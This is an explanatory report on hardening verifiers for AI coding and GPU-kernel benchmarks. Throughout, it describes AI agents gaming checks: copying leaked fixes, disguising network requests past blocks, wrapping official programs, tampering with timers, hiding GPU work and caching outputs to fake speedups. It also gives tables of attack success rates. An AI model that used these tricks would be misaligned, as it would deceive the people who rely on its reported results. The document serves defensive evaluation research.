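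Removing the whole git history also deprives an honest agent of a record that engineers often consult to learn why some code exists. An author who wants to keep that record can remove only the commits made after the task's starting point, but an older commit sometimes reveals the answer, especially if the bug is one the developers had fixed before. In either case, the author should confirm that git cannot find the fix's commit ID in the finished image, because deleting a branch or tag removes only a name and can leave the commit itself in storage.

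### Answers on the web

An agent with network access can download the fix instead. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, report that one frontier model had copied solutions from GitHub, the main public host for software projects, on 351 tasks it solved. Only 237 of those passes remained after they blocked the site. They also cite SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a separate repair of the same benchmark. Blocking leaks there turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 of its failures into passes.

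Blocking individual sites isn't enough. After Adams and colleagues blocked GitHub, agents tried web archives, other code hosts and package registries, which distribute released versions of software. One agent tried to download another version of Astropy to read the function it was supposed to fix. The block also interfered with the benchmark, which needed GitHub to install dependencies.

Dan and colleagues solve both problems by setting network access separately for each phase. The container has full access during setup and grading, but while the agent works it can reach only the server that runs the model. Some agent software has search tools that run outside the container, so the researchers turn those off too. In one run, Gemini disguised a request for a software package as traffic to the model's server, but the network restrictions still blocked it.

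Anyone who cuts off an agent's network access should first install every permitted dependency. In several of Dan and colleagues' runs, agents that could not download a package built a fake one outside the project's files. These runs passed in the agent's own container but failed in a clean one, where the fake was missing.

Some tasks need the web. One Terminal-Bench task asks for the moves in a video of the text adventure *Zork*, which the agent has to download from YouTube. GPT-5.4 searched a speedrunning site for the list of moves. The task's author could put the video in the image and cut off the network, or record a new game that nobody has described online. Adams and colleagues also tried telling the model not to use online solutions. This reduced the cheating but didn't end it, though it did make clear to the agent what counted as cheating.

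Research and copying can be hard to tell apart. In another Terminal-Bench task, about rendering an image, an agent found a small published program that solved a similar problem and drew on it. Adams and colleagues hesitate to call that cheating, since engineers solve problems this way all the time. A task author who wants to forbid it should say so in the instruction and block the network.

No network setting removes what a model remembers from training. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that the public fixes in their benchmark are older than the models they tested. Zeng, Liu and Lin looked for remembered code in one task, which asked agents to speed up a text-processing library after its optimised code had been removed. In the median run, 9% of the agent's new lines also appeared in the original library, and the highest share in any run was 21%. Some of those matches are ordinary lines that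 any programmer might write, but the comparison would also miss remembered code with different variable names.

Altered tests catch an agent that remembered a list of outputs, but not one that remembered a working program, because the program computes the altered answers correctly too. Relying on a remembered program may be acceptable if the task is only meant to test whether the agent can deliver working software. Testing whether the agent can solve unfamiliar problems requires a problem that nobody had published before the model was trained.

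### A wrapped copy of the official program

Protocol Buffers is a Google format for exchanging structured data, and its official compiler, protoc, turns descriptions of the data into program code. In one *Multi-step SWE* task, the agent has to write such a compiler in C. While testing their own verifiers, Zeng, Liu and Lin submitted a short C program that only forwarded its input to protoc. They had hidden protoc in a compressed file that the build unpacked, and the submission passed.

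The verifier had rebuilt the program from source, but the build produced the official compiler. More hidden cases would not have helped, because the official compiler is right on all of them. In the formula above, *f* is therefore zero and the wrapper always passes. The verifier has to check where the work happens as well as whether the output is correct.

Zeng, Liu and Lin now search every file the agent can write, including the contents of compressed files, for code from the official project. Their verifiers also check for foreign executables and monitor whether the submitted program passes its work to another process. For the PHP and Ruby interpreters, they compare the structure of the agent's source code with that of the official source, which can reveal a copy with renamed variables.

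An agent could still encrypt the copy or store it as numbers in a source file, so a search for known code can miss it. The author can narrow the agent's options by accepting only source files in the required language, limiting their size, and preventing the submitted program from starting other programs or loading new code while it runs. Each restriction might also reject honest work. For example, a compiler may legitimately contain large tables, and some projects generate part of their source during the build.

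The instruction also has to prohibit copying, as most instructions in *Multi-step SWE* do. Otherwise, calling the official compiler is a sensible way to get correct output, and many engineers would do it.

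## Checking numerical results and speed

Even with hidden inputs, a verifier can pass a wrong answer if it compares numbers too loosely. But it can rarely require an exact match, because computers round most fractions, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Two correct programs may therefore give slightly different results, so the verifier's author has to decide how large a difference to allow. If the task also scores speed, the author has to measure time in a way the submission can't influence.

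Most of the evidence comes from KernelBench, where a model writes kernels (programs that run on a graphics processor, or GPU) to replace standard operations with faster versions.

### How an output of zeros can pass

The usual test compares each submitted value *a* with the reference value *b* and passes it if

|*a* − *b*| ≤ atol + rtol·|*b*|.

The relative tolerance, rtol, allows a larger error on larger values. The absolute tolerance, atol, allows a fixed amount of error, which is needed near zero because rtol allows almost none there.

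Suppose every correct value is 0.001 and the absolute and relative tolerances are both 0.01. The allowed error is 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.001, or 0.01001. An output of all zeros is wrong by 0.001, so it passes. An output of 0.01 everywhere also passes, even though it is ten times too large.

Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, found this fault in KernelBench. The benchmark sets both tolerances to 0.01 for 16-bit numbers, and an output of all zeros then passes 4 of the 60 single-operation problems they examined. The worst case is softmax, which turns each row of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1. Each row in that problem has 393,216 entries, so a typical correct value is about 0.0000025, or 4,000 times smaller than the tolerance.

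Two kernels in their own results had passed this way. One applied softmax to blocks of 1,024 entries instead of whole rows, so each row added up to 384 rather than 1. It scored a 1.74× speedup, and the researchers treated it as their best result for two days. The other wrote only 0.3% of its output and scored 283×. They investigated it only because no GPU could have moved the data that fast. KernelBench's check for cheating missed both kernels because it looks for calls to existing library functions, and neither kernel made any.

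### Changing the inputs or the comparison

An author who already runs the check on trivial outputs, as suggested earlier, can find this fault by including an output of all zeros. The simplest repair is often to scale the inputs so that the correct outputs are much larger than atol. Agarwal and colleagues needed this repair when they wrote 12 new problems based on recommender systems. In one draft problem, the largest correct value was 0.0125, barely above the tolerance. After they enlarged the starting values, the largest output in every problem was at least 38.9 times the tolerance.

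Scaling doesn't help when the operation cancels it out. Dividing a vector by its own length, for example, gives the same result however large the vector is. The author can then measure the error relative to the whole output:

*E* = ‖*a* − *b*‖ / ‖*b*‖,

where ‖*x*‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. An output of zeros always gives *E* = 1, whatever the scale. Agarwal and colleagues require *E* to be below 0.02, which both faulty softmax kernels fail by a wide margin.

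Large entries can hide errors in small ones, though. If half the correct values are 1,000 and the other half are 1, a program that gets every 1,000 right but returns 0 in place of every 1 has *E* = 0.001 and passes. For outputs like these, the author should calculate *E* separately for groups of similar size.

Agarwal and colleagues also check known properties, such as softmax rows adding up to 1, and measure how much of its output a kernel wrote. They compare that share with the share of nonzero entries in the reference output instead of requiring 100%. One legitimate kernel that multiplied triangular matrices wrote 50.01% of its output, because the rest is always zero.

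Large random inputs create another problem by making averages predictable. Zhong and colleagues list a known fake that returns the expected value of a loss function, which measures the difference between predictions and targets. If the predictions and targets are a million pairs of independent standard normal numbers, their mean squared difference is almost always within 0.01 of 2. Absolute and relative tolerances of 0.01 together allow an error of about 0.03, so a program that always returns 2 will pass. Multiplying the predictions by a new random factor in each test makes the answer vary. A program could still estimate it from a small sample of the data, so the test's author should also put a few very large differences at random positions.

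### Testing awkward shapes

GPU kernels usually process data in blocks of fixed size, and a kernel that works on full blocks may fail on a partly filled one. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) describes a softmax kernel that fills the unused part of its last block with zeros. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each entry, and *e*⁰ is 1, so every unused place adds 1 to the row's total. The fault appears when a row has 3 entries but not when it has 256, because 256 entries leave no unused space.

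Sarkar tested 15 correct kernels and nine with deliberate faults. All nine faulty kernels passed a conventional check at one fixed shape. A stricter verifier, which varied the shapes and compared the results with a 64-bit calculation, caught all nine and passed all 15 correct ones.

The choice of test inputs affects both how many faults a check catches and how many correct kernels it fails. Sarkar (2026), in *Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs*, compared seven ways of choosing inputs. Tests that used only boundary shapes caught faults 78% of the time and failed no correct kernels. Tests with extreme values caught them 99% of the time but also failed 94% of the correct kernels. Those inputs included infinity and NaN, the marker for an undefined result, and the verifier treated any NaN in the output as an error, even where it was the right answer. A check that uses such inputs can instead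 require NaN in the same places as in the reference output.

Sarkar wrote the faults himself, so his results don't show how often models make such mistakes. In *The Output-Space Hypothesis*, Biberstein, Devietti and Naik (2026) examined 6,988 AI-written kernels that had all passed tests on random inputs. Their tool, which checks one output position for all possible inputs, found faults in 600 of the kernels, or nearly 9%.

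### Setting the tolerance from measured error

A good way to choose a tolerance is to run correct implementations on the verifier's own inputs, at the precision the task allows, and compare their outputs with a 64-bit reference. The differences show how much error legitimate rounding produces. This is better than choosing a tolerance by habit, as authors often do.

The check's author still has to turn those measurements into a tolerance. Sarkar's *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels* (2026) sets it at 1.5 times the 95th-percentile error. An earlier method cited in the paper uses the largest error in 100,000 trials plus 20%. Suppose 95% of errors are below 0.0004 and the largest is 0.001. Sarkar's rule gives a tolerance of 0.0006, and the earlier one gives 0.0012. Sarkar's rule catches smaller faults, but it would fail the correct run that produced the largest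 error. If a single bad case fails a submission, the earlier rule seems safer, provided that a trivial output still fails.

A uniformly strict tolerance doesn't solve the problem either. *The FM Agent* (2025) reports tightening KernelBench's tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001. KernelBench now uses 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers, but an output of all zeros still passes two of the 60 problems. That limit would be too strict for 16-bit outputs. Neighbouring 16-bit numbers between 1 and 2 are at least 0.00098 apart, so a correct result that differed from the reference by one rounding step would fail.

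The instruction should also specify the acceptable precision. A kernel can gain speed by converting its inputs to a less precise format, and a loose tolerance will often hide the loss of precision. Zhong and colleagues called some submissions of this kind "arguably legitimate" and raised the speedup threshold for a successful attack from 10× to 12× to exclude them.

### How KernelBench measures speed

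KernelBench's original verifier works in four steps:

1. It compiles the submitted kernel and runs it and the reference on the same random inputs. *KernelBench* (2025) specifies five inputs per problem.
2. It checks that the two outputs have the same shape.
3. It compares their values using the tolerance test above.
4. It measures how long each program takes by the clock and divides the reference's time by the submission's. If the reference takes 6 milliseconds and the submission takes 2, the speedup is 3×.

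The submission runs in the same process as the timer, so it can replace the clock, just as submissions to the Astropy task replaced NumPy's comparison function. If the new clock always returns the same number, the measured time is zero and the speedup is infinite. Zhong and colleagues suggest checking that the timer is intact or moving it to a process the agent can't modify. Moving it is safer, because the submission could also tamper with a check that runs in its own process.

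A timer can miss work even if the agent hasn't tampered with it. When a Python program calls a GPU, the call usually returns as soon as the work is in a queue, called a stream, so the verifier has to wait for the GPU to finish before it stops the timer. KernelBench waited only for the main stream. *CUDA-L1* (2025), which describes a model trained by reinforcement learning to write kernels, reports that the model learned to put work on other streams, where the timer didn't count it. The verifier can prevent this by waiting for every stream.

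The speedup is a ratio, so a submission can also raise it by slowing the reference. In one of Zhong and colleagues' runs, the submission found the reference program in memory and gave it extra work before each timed call, and KernelBench reported a speedup of 93,862×.

The reference's leftover output can also help a submission pass by accident. After the reference finishes, the GPU may reuse the memory that held its output. A submission that allocates memory and writes nothing to it may then get a buffer that already contains the correct answer. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) prevents this by keeping the reference output in memory until the comparison is over, so that its space can't be reallocated to the submission.

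### Safeguards in robust-kbench and CUDA Agent

*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025) shows kernels that passed KernelBench with fake speedups of 50× to 120×. It introduces a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench, which tests operations from more varied starting states and estimates running time in several ways. The benchmark can also test the backward pass, which computes the gradients used to adjust a neural network's weights during training. A kernel that returns a stored or constant output must also produce correct gradients to pass this test.

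*CUDA Agent* (2026) describes a system for training models to write kernels, with five safeguards:

- File permissions stop the agent from editing the test and timing scripts.
- The submission can't call PyTorch's ready-made functions in place of its own kernel.
- Each kernel must give correct results on five random inputs.
- The timer waits for the GPU, runs the kernel a few times to warm up, and averages repeated measurements.
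- The agent has no web search.

These measures leave some gaps. File permissions don't help if the submission shares a process with the timer, and five random inputs of one shape have the weaknesses Sarkar found. The published results suggest at least one gap mattered. Zhong and colleagues describe a trick in which a submission turns on a faster, less precise mode for itself and turns it off before the reference runs. At least nine of ten simple-task results sampled from CUDA Agent's public archive fit that pattern. The verifier could prevent a submission from changing the reference's settings by choosing them itself and starting the reference in a separate process.

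### Six layers of defence

Zhong and colleagues hardened KernelBench's verifier by having one model attack it and another repair it, over and over. The final version has six layers of defence:

| Layer | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Separate processes for the reference and the submission | Keep the submission from changing the reference or reading its results |
| Saved copies of basic functions, made before the submission loads | Make sure the verifier uses the original functions |
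| Limits on inspecting the running program | Keep the submission from reading the verifier's variables or learning which check is under way |
| Rejection of outputs that postpone their calculation | Make the work happen while the clock is running |
| Waiting for all streams, with a random number of warm-up runs | Count all the work and hide which run is the timed one |
| Unpredictable random seeds | Keep the submission from preparing answers in advance |

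The researchers tested the result on one task, square matrix multiplication, because all the simple KernelBench tasks use the same verifier. They collected the attacking kernels once and graded them with both the old and the new verifier. None of the attackers had seen either verifier's source code. An attack counted as successful if it passed the correctness check and reported at least a 12× speedup.

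| Attacker | Help given | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Known exploits | 62% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | None | 76% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Known exploits | 44% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 61% | 0% |

After the researchers relaxed two defences that had rejected legitimate work, honest kernels passed 98% of the time for Gemini and 92% for Opus. Each 0% in the rows without help comes from 49 attempts, so by the formula used earlier for random test cases, the true success rate could be as high as about 6%.

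### Timing from outside the process

In October, Zeng and colleagues tested 53 KernelBench tasks with newer attackers. They moved each verifier to a fresh container and measured GPU time with a profiler outside the submission's process. They then ran up to 15 rounds of attack and repair. An attack counted as successful if its reported speedup was at least 10× and a model judge confirmed it was a hack.

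| Attacker | Verifier | Given known exploits | No help | Given the verifier's source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Original | 88.7% | 85.5% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Separate, with outside timing | 0.0% | 0.0% | 96.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | After repairs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 62.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Original | 67.9% | 93.1% | 98.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Separate, with outside timing | 3.8% | 3.1% | 92.5% |
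| Claude Opus 5 | After repairs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 81.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Original | 27.7% | 50.9% | 64.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Separate, with outside timing | 0.6% | 1.3% | 74.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | After repairs | 0.6% | 1.9% | 44.0% |

Separation and outside timing together stopped nearly all attacks by models that couldn't read the verifier. Zeng and colleagues introduced both at once, so their results don't show how much timing contributed by itself. The repairs hardly lowered success on honest attempts, and every model still solved more than 90% of them.

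The two changes did little against attackers that had the source, and later repairs helped only partly. GPT-5.6 Sol still succeeded in 62.9% of attempts and Opus 5 in 81.1%. Sol beat 90.6% of the verifiers at least once in three attempts, and Opus 5 beat 88.7%. The zeros in June came from attackers without the source, so the two studies don't conflict. An author should keep a speed verifier's source away from the agent but not rely on secrecy alone, since the agent may guess how the verifier works.

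The averaging task described earlier shows what those attackers exploited. Once the submission could no longer reach the reference program or its results, it returned correct answers during the correctness check and zeros to save time during the timed runs. The repair model then made the verifier check the output of every timed run. Every timed run used the same input, so the next submission calculated the answer once and returned the stored copy. The verifier then supplied a new input for each run, in the same order for the reference and the submission. Each input took up about 8 GiB, so the verifier had to create and discard them one at a time.

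Opus 5 later found another way to pass the check. Its submission did the real work on the CPU, which the profiler didn't time, and gave the GPU only tiny operations. A verifier could catch this by also measuring total elapsed time from outside the process and rejecting any run that took much longer than expected from its GPU time.

### A cache that looked like fast encryption

Zeng, Liu and Lin had the same problem with stored results in a *Multi-step SWE* task based on BoringSSL, Google's cryptography library. They removed the library's optimised code and asked the agent to make it fast again without changing any output. The reference solution made one function, which uses the standard encryption method AES, 38 times faster, but a test attack on an early verifier made it appear 194 times faster.

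A single call is too short to time reliably, so timing programs repeat it many times. The attack stored its outputs and returned them when the same inputs came back. After the first call, the verifier was mostly timing lookups. A correctness check could not detect the attack because the outputs were correct.

Zeng, Liu and Lin fixed this by changing the inputs on every timed call. Anyone who uses this fix should prepare the inputs before starting the clock. Suppose the original function takes 10 microseconds and the improved one takes 1. If the timing includes 1 microsecond of input preparation for each, a 10× speedup is measured as 5.5× (11 ÷ 2).

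Their verifiers also use different inputs for checking correctness and measuring speed, so a function can't reuse results it stored during the correctness check. A function could still return correct results during the correctness check and nonsense during timing, as in the averaging task. To rule that out, the verifier can save some outputs from the timed calls and check them after timing ends. The verifier also has to confirm that the function it times is the one the library uses.

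### Turning speed into a reward

For each optimisation step, *Multi-step SWE* calculates the reward as

*r* = *c* · *v*.

Here *c* is 1 if the library's outputs are correct, *v* is 1 if its overall speedup is greater than the reference solution's, and each is 0 otherwise. The overall speedup is the geometric mean of the individual functions' speedups. Any function that became slower counts as 1×.

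Suppose an agent changes three functions, with speedups of 8×, 2× and 0.5×, and the threshold is 2.3×. The function that slowed down counts as 1×, so the geometric mean is the cube root of 8 × 2 × 1, or about 2.5×. If every output is correct, then *c* = 1, *v* = 1 and the reward is 1, but a single wrong output makes the reward 0 regardless of speed.

Without the rule about slower functions, the mean would be exactly 2× and the agent would fail. It passes even though one function now takes twice as long. An author who cares about every function can add a separate limit on slowdowns.

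The geometric mean reduces the effect of one extreme result but doesn't remove it. If an agent fakes a 194× speedup on one of three functions and leaves the other two unchanged, the ordinary average is 65× and the geometric mean is 5.8×, which is still above the 2.3× threshold. Agents have a reason to fake speedups, because 88.2% of the optimisation steps that missed full credit had correct outputs but weren't fast enough.

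A yes-or-no reward limits how much a fake can earn. If the reward is the speedup itself, 99 honest runs at 1.2× and one fake at 283× average 4×, and most of that comes from the fake. Training would then push the model strongly towards the fake. With a yes-or-no reward, however, a kernel just below the threshold earns nothing, and small timing errors can decide the result. Agarwal and colleagues found that three claimed speedups disappeared when they timed the kernels again. Repeating measurements near the threshold reduces this risk.

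The choice of baseline affects the reward too. In one of Agarwal and colleagues' recommender problems, ordinary PyTorch took 0.182 milliseconds and PyTorch's automatic compiler took 0.044. A new kernel that took 0.09 milliseconds would be about twice as fast as ordinary PyTorch but half as fast as the compiler's version. Agarwal and colleagues compare each kernel with the fastest available baseline, so an agent earns no credit for beating only a slower one.

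Hardware also limits how fast a believable result can be. The softmax kernel has to read 1.6 billion 16-bit numbers and write as many, about 6.4 GB in total. The GPUs in that study can move roughly 1.5 TB per second in practice, so the job should take at least about 4 milliseconds. A verifier can calculate this minimum time for each problem. If a score implies a much shorter time, the verifier can withhold it until someone has examined it.

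## Keeping correct solutions from being rejected

Honest submissions also have to meet every condition that an author adds to stop fakes. Even small risks add up. Suppose each of *m* assertions wrongly fails a share *q* of correct solutions, independently of the others. The whole verifier then wrongly fails

1 − (1 − *q*)ᵐ

of them. With ten assertions and a 2% risk in each, that is 18%. Risks also build up across the steps of a long task. The median *Multi-step SWE* task has eight steps, and an agent solves it only by passing all of them. If each step's verifier wrongly failed 2% of correct work, an agent that never made a mistake would still miss 15% of such tasks.

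### Stating what the verifier checks

Bercovich wants instructions specific enough that "meeting them implies passing the tests". Zeng, Liu and Lin turn this into a rule that a reviewer can apply to each assertion. The instruction must state the graded behaviour, or the behaviour must follow from a source that the agent can consult, such as a language standard, a project's release notes or the original application. The source must exist independently of the benchmark, and the verifier should be based on the same source where possible. This keeps the quirks of one solution from becoming requirements.

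To apply the rule, the author can write beside each assertion the sentence in the instruction or source that justifies it. If no sentence does, the author has to add one to the instruction or remove the assertion. This process exposes unstated requirements. The method described earlier instead starts from the instruction, to find requirements that nothing checks.

Old tests also need updating when the requirements change. In Lua 5.2, dividing 10 by 2 prints 5. Lua 5.3 distinguishes integers from floating-point numbers, and the same division prints 5.0. A test kept from the earlier step would reject a correct upgrade, so the verifiers in *Multi-step SWE* check for the new result wherever the source changes the old one.

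The verifiers also examine a program through the interface that the instruction specifies (a command line, network protocol or file format), so an agent can organise the code behind it in any way. A few checks read the source code, but only to enforce rules that the instruction states, such as the programming language. Zeng, Liu and Lin expect that some of their verifiers may still reject correct behaviour, even after two rounds of expert review.

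### Libraries, permissions and formats

Bercovich has reviewed many tasks that break this rule. Some tests check that Pandas, a Python library for handling tables, is installed, although the instruction never mentions it. The task's author can delete such a test and check only the output.

The Linux permissions task described earlier has the same problem, though less obviously. Suppose only editors may write to a folder. An agent can give the folder to a group that contains the editors, or attach an access control list, which grants rights to named users. A test that requires particular permission bits may accept only one of these arrangements. A verifier that tries to write to the folder as an editor and then as an outsider accepts both, and still rejects a folder that everyone can write to.

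A verifier can also reject a correct answer because of its format. An agent that writes "$12.50" where the verifier requires the number 12.5 has probably read the invoice correctly. Bercovich agrees that models should get formats right, but he does not think formatting should be what makes a task hard. The task author can specify the format in one line with an example, or have the verifier convert harmless variants before comparing them. The verifier should convert only variants with one possible meaning. "1,250" means 1250 in some countries and 1.25 in others, so guessing would reintroduce errors. If another program has to read the output, the exact format is a requirement, and the instruction should say so.

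The reference solution can rely on a requirement that the task never states, because its author already knows the answer. Bercovich describes an invoice task whose solution corrected misspelled entries by edit distance, the number of single-character changes between two words. The author could just as easily have invented misspellings that this method misses, so an agent with a different but sensible cleaning rule might fail. Bercovich looks for reference solutions that investigate the system before fixing it, since one that goes straight to the fix may depend on something the agent cannot learn.

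Undisclosed memory or time limits also cause false rejects. Bercovich notes that when resources are tight, a task can pass on one machine and fail on an almost identical one.

The best way to find these faults is to read failed runs. Bercovich suggests running an agent five times and looking for what the failures have in common. If all five runs produce reasonable work and fail on the same assertion, the assertion is suspect. Sometimes the agent is at fault, though. GPT-5 failed one task because it opened a text editor it could not operate and got stuck.

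### OpenAI's audits of two benchmarks

OpenAI's work on SWE-bench suggests that false rejects are hard to remove by reading alone. SWE-bench grades each bug fix with tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* called those tests "often overly specific". In the 2024 review behind that announcement, three experts examined each of 1,699 tasks. Annotators flagged 61.1% of the sampled tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions, according to Zeng, Liu and Lin. OpenAI kept 500 tasks as SWE-bench Verified.

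Many faulty tests survived. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they raised. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%), or 16.4% of the whole benchmark. Some of the 362 unaudited tasks may be faulty too.

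In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution did not need. One task is to add support for type hints to pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python code. The developers' fix added a function called get_annotation, which the tests import by name but the bug report never mentions. A solution that uses any other name fails before any test runs. A verifier could instead run pyreverse on a small file and check that the type appears in the diagram.

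In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the task description left out. One description reports a single fault in a function from SymPy, a mathematics library. But the developers had fixed three faults in one change, and the tests cover all three, so an agent that repairs only the reported fault fails. The author could remove the extra tests or add the other two faults to the description.

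These tests also favour models that have memorised the original fix over models that reason well without having seen it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the task description did not clearly specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorised the parameter from a later release of Django.

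OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Later that year it audited SWE-Bench Pro and withdrew the recommendation. In the audit, described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the 731). Human engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken (34.1%).

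Not all of these tasks reject correct work:

| Defect | What goes wrong | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests, earlier called "narrow" | The tests require implementation details that the prompt does not mention | Rejects correct work |
| Underspecified prompts, earlier called "wide" tests | The tests require behaviour that the prompt leaves out | Rejects correct work |
| Misleading prompts | The prompt points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | Rejects work that follows the prompt |
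| Low-coverage tests | The tests check too little of the requested feature | Accepts incomplete work |

A "wide" hidden test demands more than the prompt states, though the name makes it sound lenient. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* uses the phrase "too vague" for the same defect, which also sounds lenient, but "vague" describes only the prompt.

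In a task from Open Library, an online book catalogue, the agent has to turn table-of-contents entries into formatted text. The prompt's examples put one space before a vertical bar, but the hidden tests require two, so an agent that follows the examples exactly will fail.

The agents' review found that low-coverage tests were the main problem in 4.1% of the benchmark, while the engineers put the figure at 9.4%. The other flagged tasks make up 23.3% and 24.7%, so the two reviews nearly agree on how many tasks mainly reject correct work. If all of those tasks were impossible, no model could score much above 77%, but OpenAI reports a best score of 80.3%. Either some of the tasks accept some correct solutions, or models used memory or the leaked fixes described earlier.

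The investigator agents could also read the project's code, which helped them distinguish real omissions from ambiguities that an engineer would resolve by looking at nearby code. A prompt does not have to repeat a convention that the whole project follows, but an engineer could not learn the name get_annotation from the existing code.

### Setting a threshold when honest results vary

Some honest solutions give a different result every time, so the test's author has to choose a cut-off. Bercovich had this problem with a task about word2vec, a method that represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar ways. If you take the numbers for "queen", subtract those for "woman" and add those for "man", the result should be close to the numbers for "king". A test can rank all the words by how close they are to that result and check where "king" appears.

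Bercovich ran the task 25 times. "King" ranked anywhere from 1 to 40, and he gives no other details of the distribution. At least one run therefore ranked it first and at least one ranked it 40th, which limits what each cut-off could have done:

| "King" must be in the top | Runs rejected, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| 1 | Between 1 and 24 |
| 10 | Between 1 and 24 |
| 39 | Between 1 and 24 |
| 40 | 0 |
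| 75 | 0 |

A cut-off of 10 might reject few honest results or many, and the range alone is not enough to tell which. An author who wants a cut-off below the worst honest result has to record every rank, not just the lowest and highest.

A cut-off of 40 rejects none of the 25 runs, but it might reject a later one. By the earlier formula for random test cases, a cut-off that wrongly failed 11% of honest runs would still pass all 25 about 5% of the time. To rule out a failure rate above 5% with similar confidence, the author would need 59 honest runs without a failure. Repeated runs of one solution may also vary less than solutions from different agents, which might choose other settings or train for longer. It therefore makes sense to set the cut-off somewhat above 40, and Bercovich mentions the top 75.

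The author also has to find out what a looser cut-off lets through. If the model knows 10,000 words, a random ranking has a 0.4% chance of putting "king" in the top 40 and a 0.75% chance of putting it in the top 75, so an untrained model is still very unlikely to pass. A half-trained model is a more realistic risk. To test for this, the author can train a few poor models, perhaps on a tenth of the text, and see where they rank "king".

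If the scores of good and poor models overlap on this one analogy, no cut-off will separate them. Bercovich considered several other tests and was never satisfied with this one. A better measure might be the number of hidden analogies, out of 20, that a model gets nearly right. If honest models scored between 12 and 18 and poor ones between 0 and 5, a threshold of 8 would leave room on both sides. The author should base the threshold on models' total scores, because a model that does badly on one analogy will often do badly on others.

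The verifier can also repeat the measurement if the agent submits a training program instead of a finished model. Suppose an honest program misses the cut-off in 20% of training runs. If the verifier trains three models and requires only one to pass, the chance of rejecting the honest program falls to 0.8%. But a poor program that passes 5% of single runs would pass this check 14% of the time, so the author has to check both rates before allowing retries.

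### What hardening cost honest agents

Repairs made in response to attacks are especially likely to reject correct work, because the person or model writing them is looking at a fake. Zhong and colleagues measured this in June 2026 on 77 Terminal-Bench tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro attempted each task honestly three times with the original verifier and three times with the repaired one. The pass rate fell from 76.1% to 65.2%, and the number of tasks solved at least once fell from 65 (84.4%) to 57 (74.0%).

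The fall in attempts is statistically significant (*p* = 0.011), but the fall in tasks is not (*p* = 0.112). The smaller *p*-value probably overstates the certainty, because three attempts at one task are not independent. Zhong and colleagues treat the whole difference as lost legitimate solutions, but some of it may be a benefit, because the original verifier may have mistakenly passed honest but incomplete attempts.

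At least one repair did reject reasonable work. The agent had to debug a program for logistic regression, a method that predicts a yes-or-no outcome by adjusting a list of weights *w* to make a loss *L*(*w*) small. Attackers had faked the flag that reports when training has finished. The repair compared the program's gradient, which shows how the loss changes with each weight, with the gradient from a reference. But some honest agents had added regularisation, a common technique that penalises large weights. A typical version minimises

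*L*(*w*) + (λ/2)‖*w*‖²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Its gradient is ∇*L*(*w*) + λ*w*, which differs from the reference by λ*w* even if the program is correct.

If the task requires a particular loss, the instruction should specify it. Otherwise the verifier could test the trained program's predictions on data the agent has not seen. It could also change each weight slightly, measure the change in the program's own loss, and compare this with the gradient the program reports. It would still need the prediction test, because a program whose loss never changes could pass the gradient check by correctly reporting zero.

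The repairs did far more damage on KernelBench, where no honest kernel from Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.7 passed once the final repairs were in place. To save time, Zhong and colleagues had tested each repair only with the reference solution. That solution never calls load_inline, a PyTorch function that compiles GPU code written inside a Python file, although the task instructions show it as the standard way to submit a kernel. One defence stopped submissions from inspecting the running program, which load_inline must do to find the file that called it. Every attack also failed, but attacks would fail against any verifier that rejects everything.

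During one round, the repair model wrote its own test kernel with load_inline and narrowed the defence when the kernel failed. Honest passes rose to 94% for Gemini but only 22% for Opus. Opus's kernels often set up a connection to Nvidia's matrix library in one call and tried to reuse it in the next, but another defence ran each call in a new thread. The repair model then copied the broader defence back from other tasks, and honest passes returned to zero.

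After the run, Zhong and colleagues showed the repair model an honest kernel that had failed and asked for the smallest change that would let it pass. The model removed both restrictions. This restored the honest pass rates given earlier, and the collected attacks still failed. An author who tests a check only with the reference solution can therefore miss a fault that affects nearly every agent. Adding one more honest solution may not be enough, since Gemini's kernels would not have revealed the thread problem.

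### Three tests for every repair

In October, Zeng and colleagues accepted a repair only after it had passed three tests, which they call gates:

1. **Patch review.** A model compares the verifier before and after the repair. It blocks the repair if it removes a real check without an adequate replacement, hides the tests, or sets a stricter numerical tolerance than the benchmark defines.
2. **Replay.** The repaired verifier grades a stored set of honest solutions, including the reference solution where it is usable, and must pass all of them.
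3. **A fresh solve.** A new agent attempts the task from the original instruction, without seeing the reference solution or the verifier. If it passes, its solution can join the stored set.

When a repair fails, the repair model receives the reason and tries again. The last accepted verifier stays in place until a new one passes.

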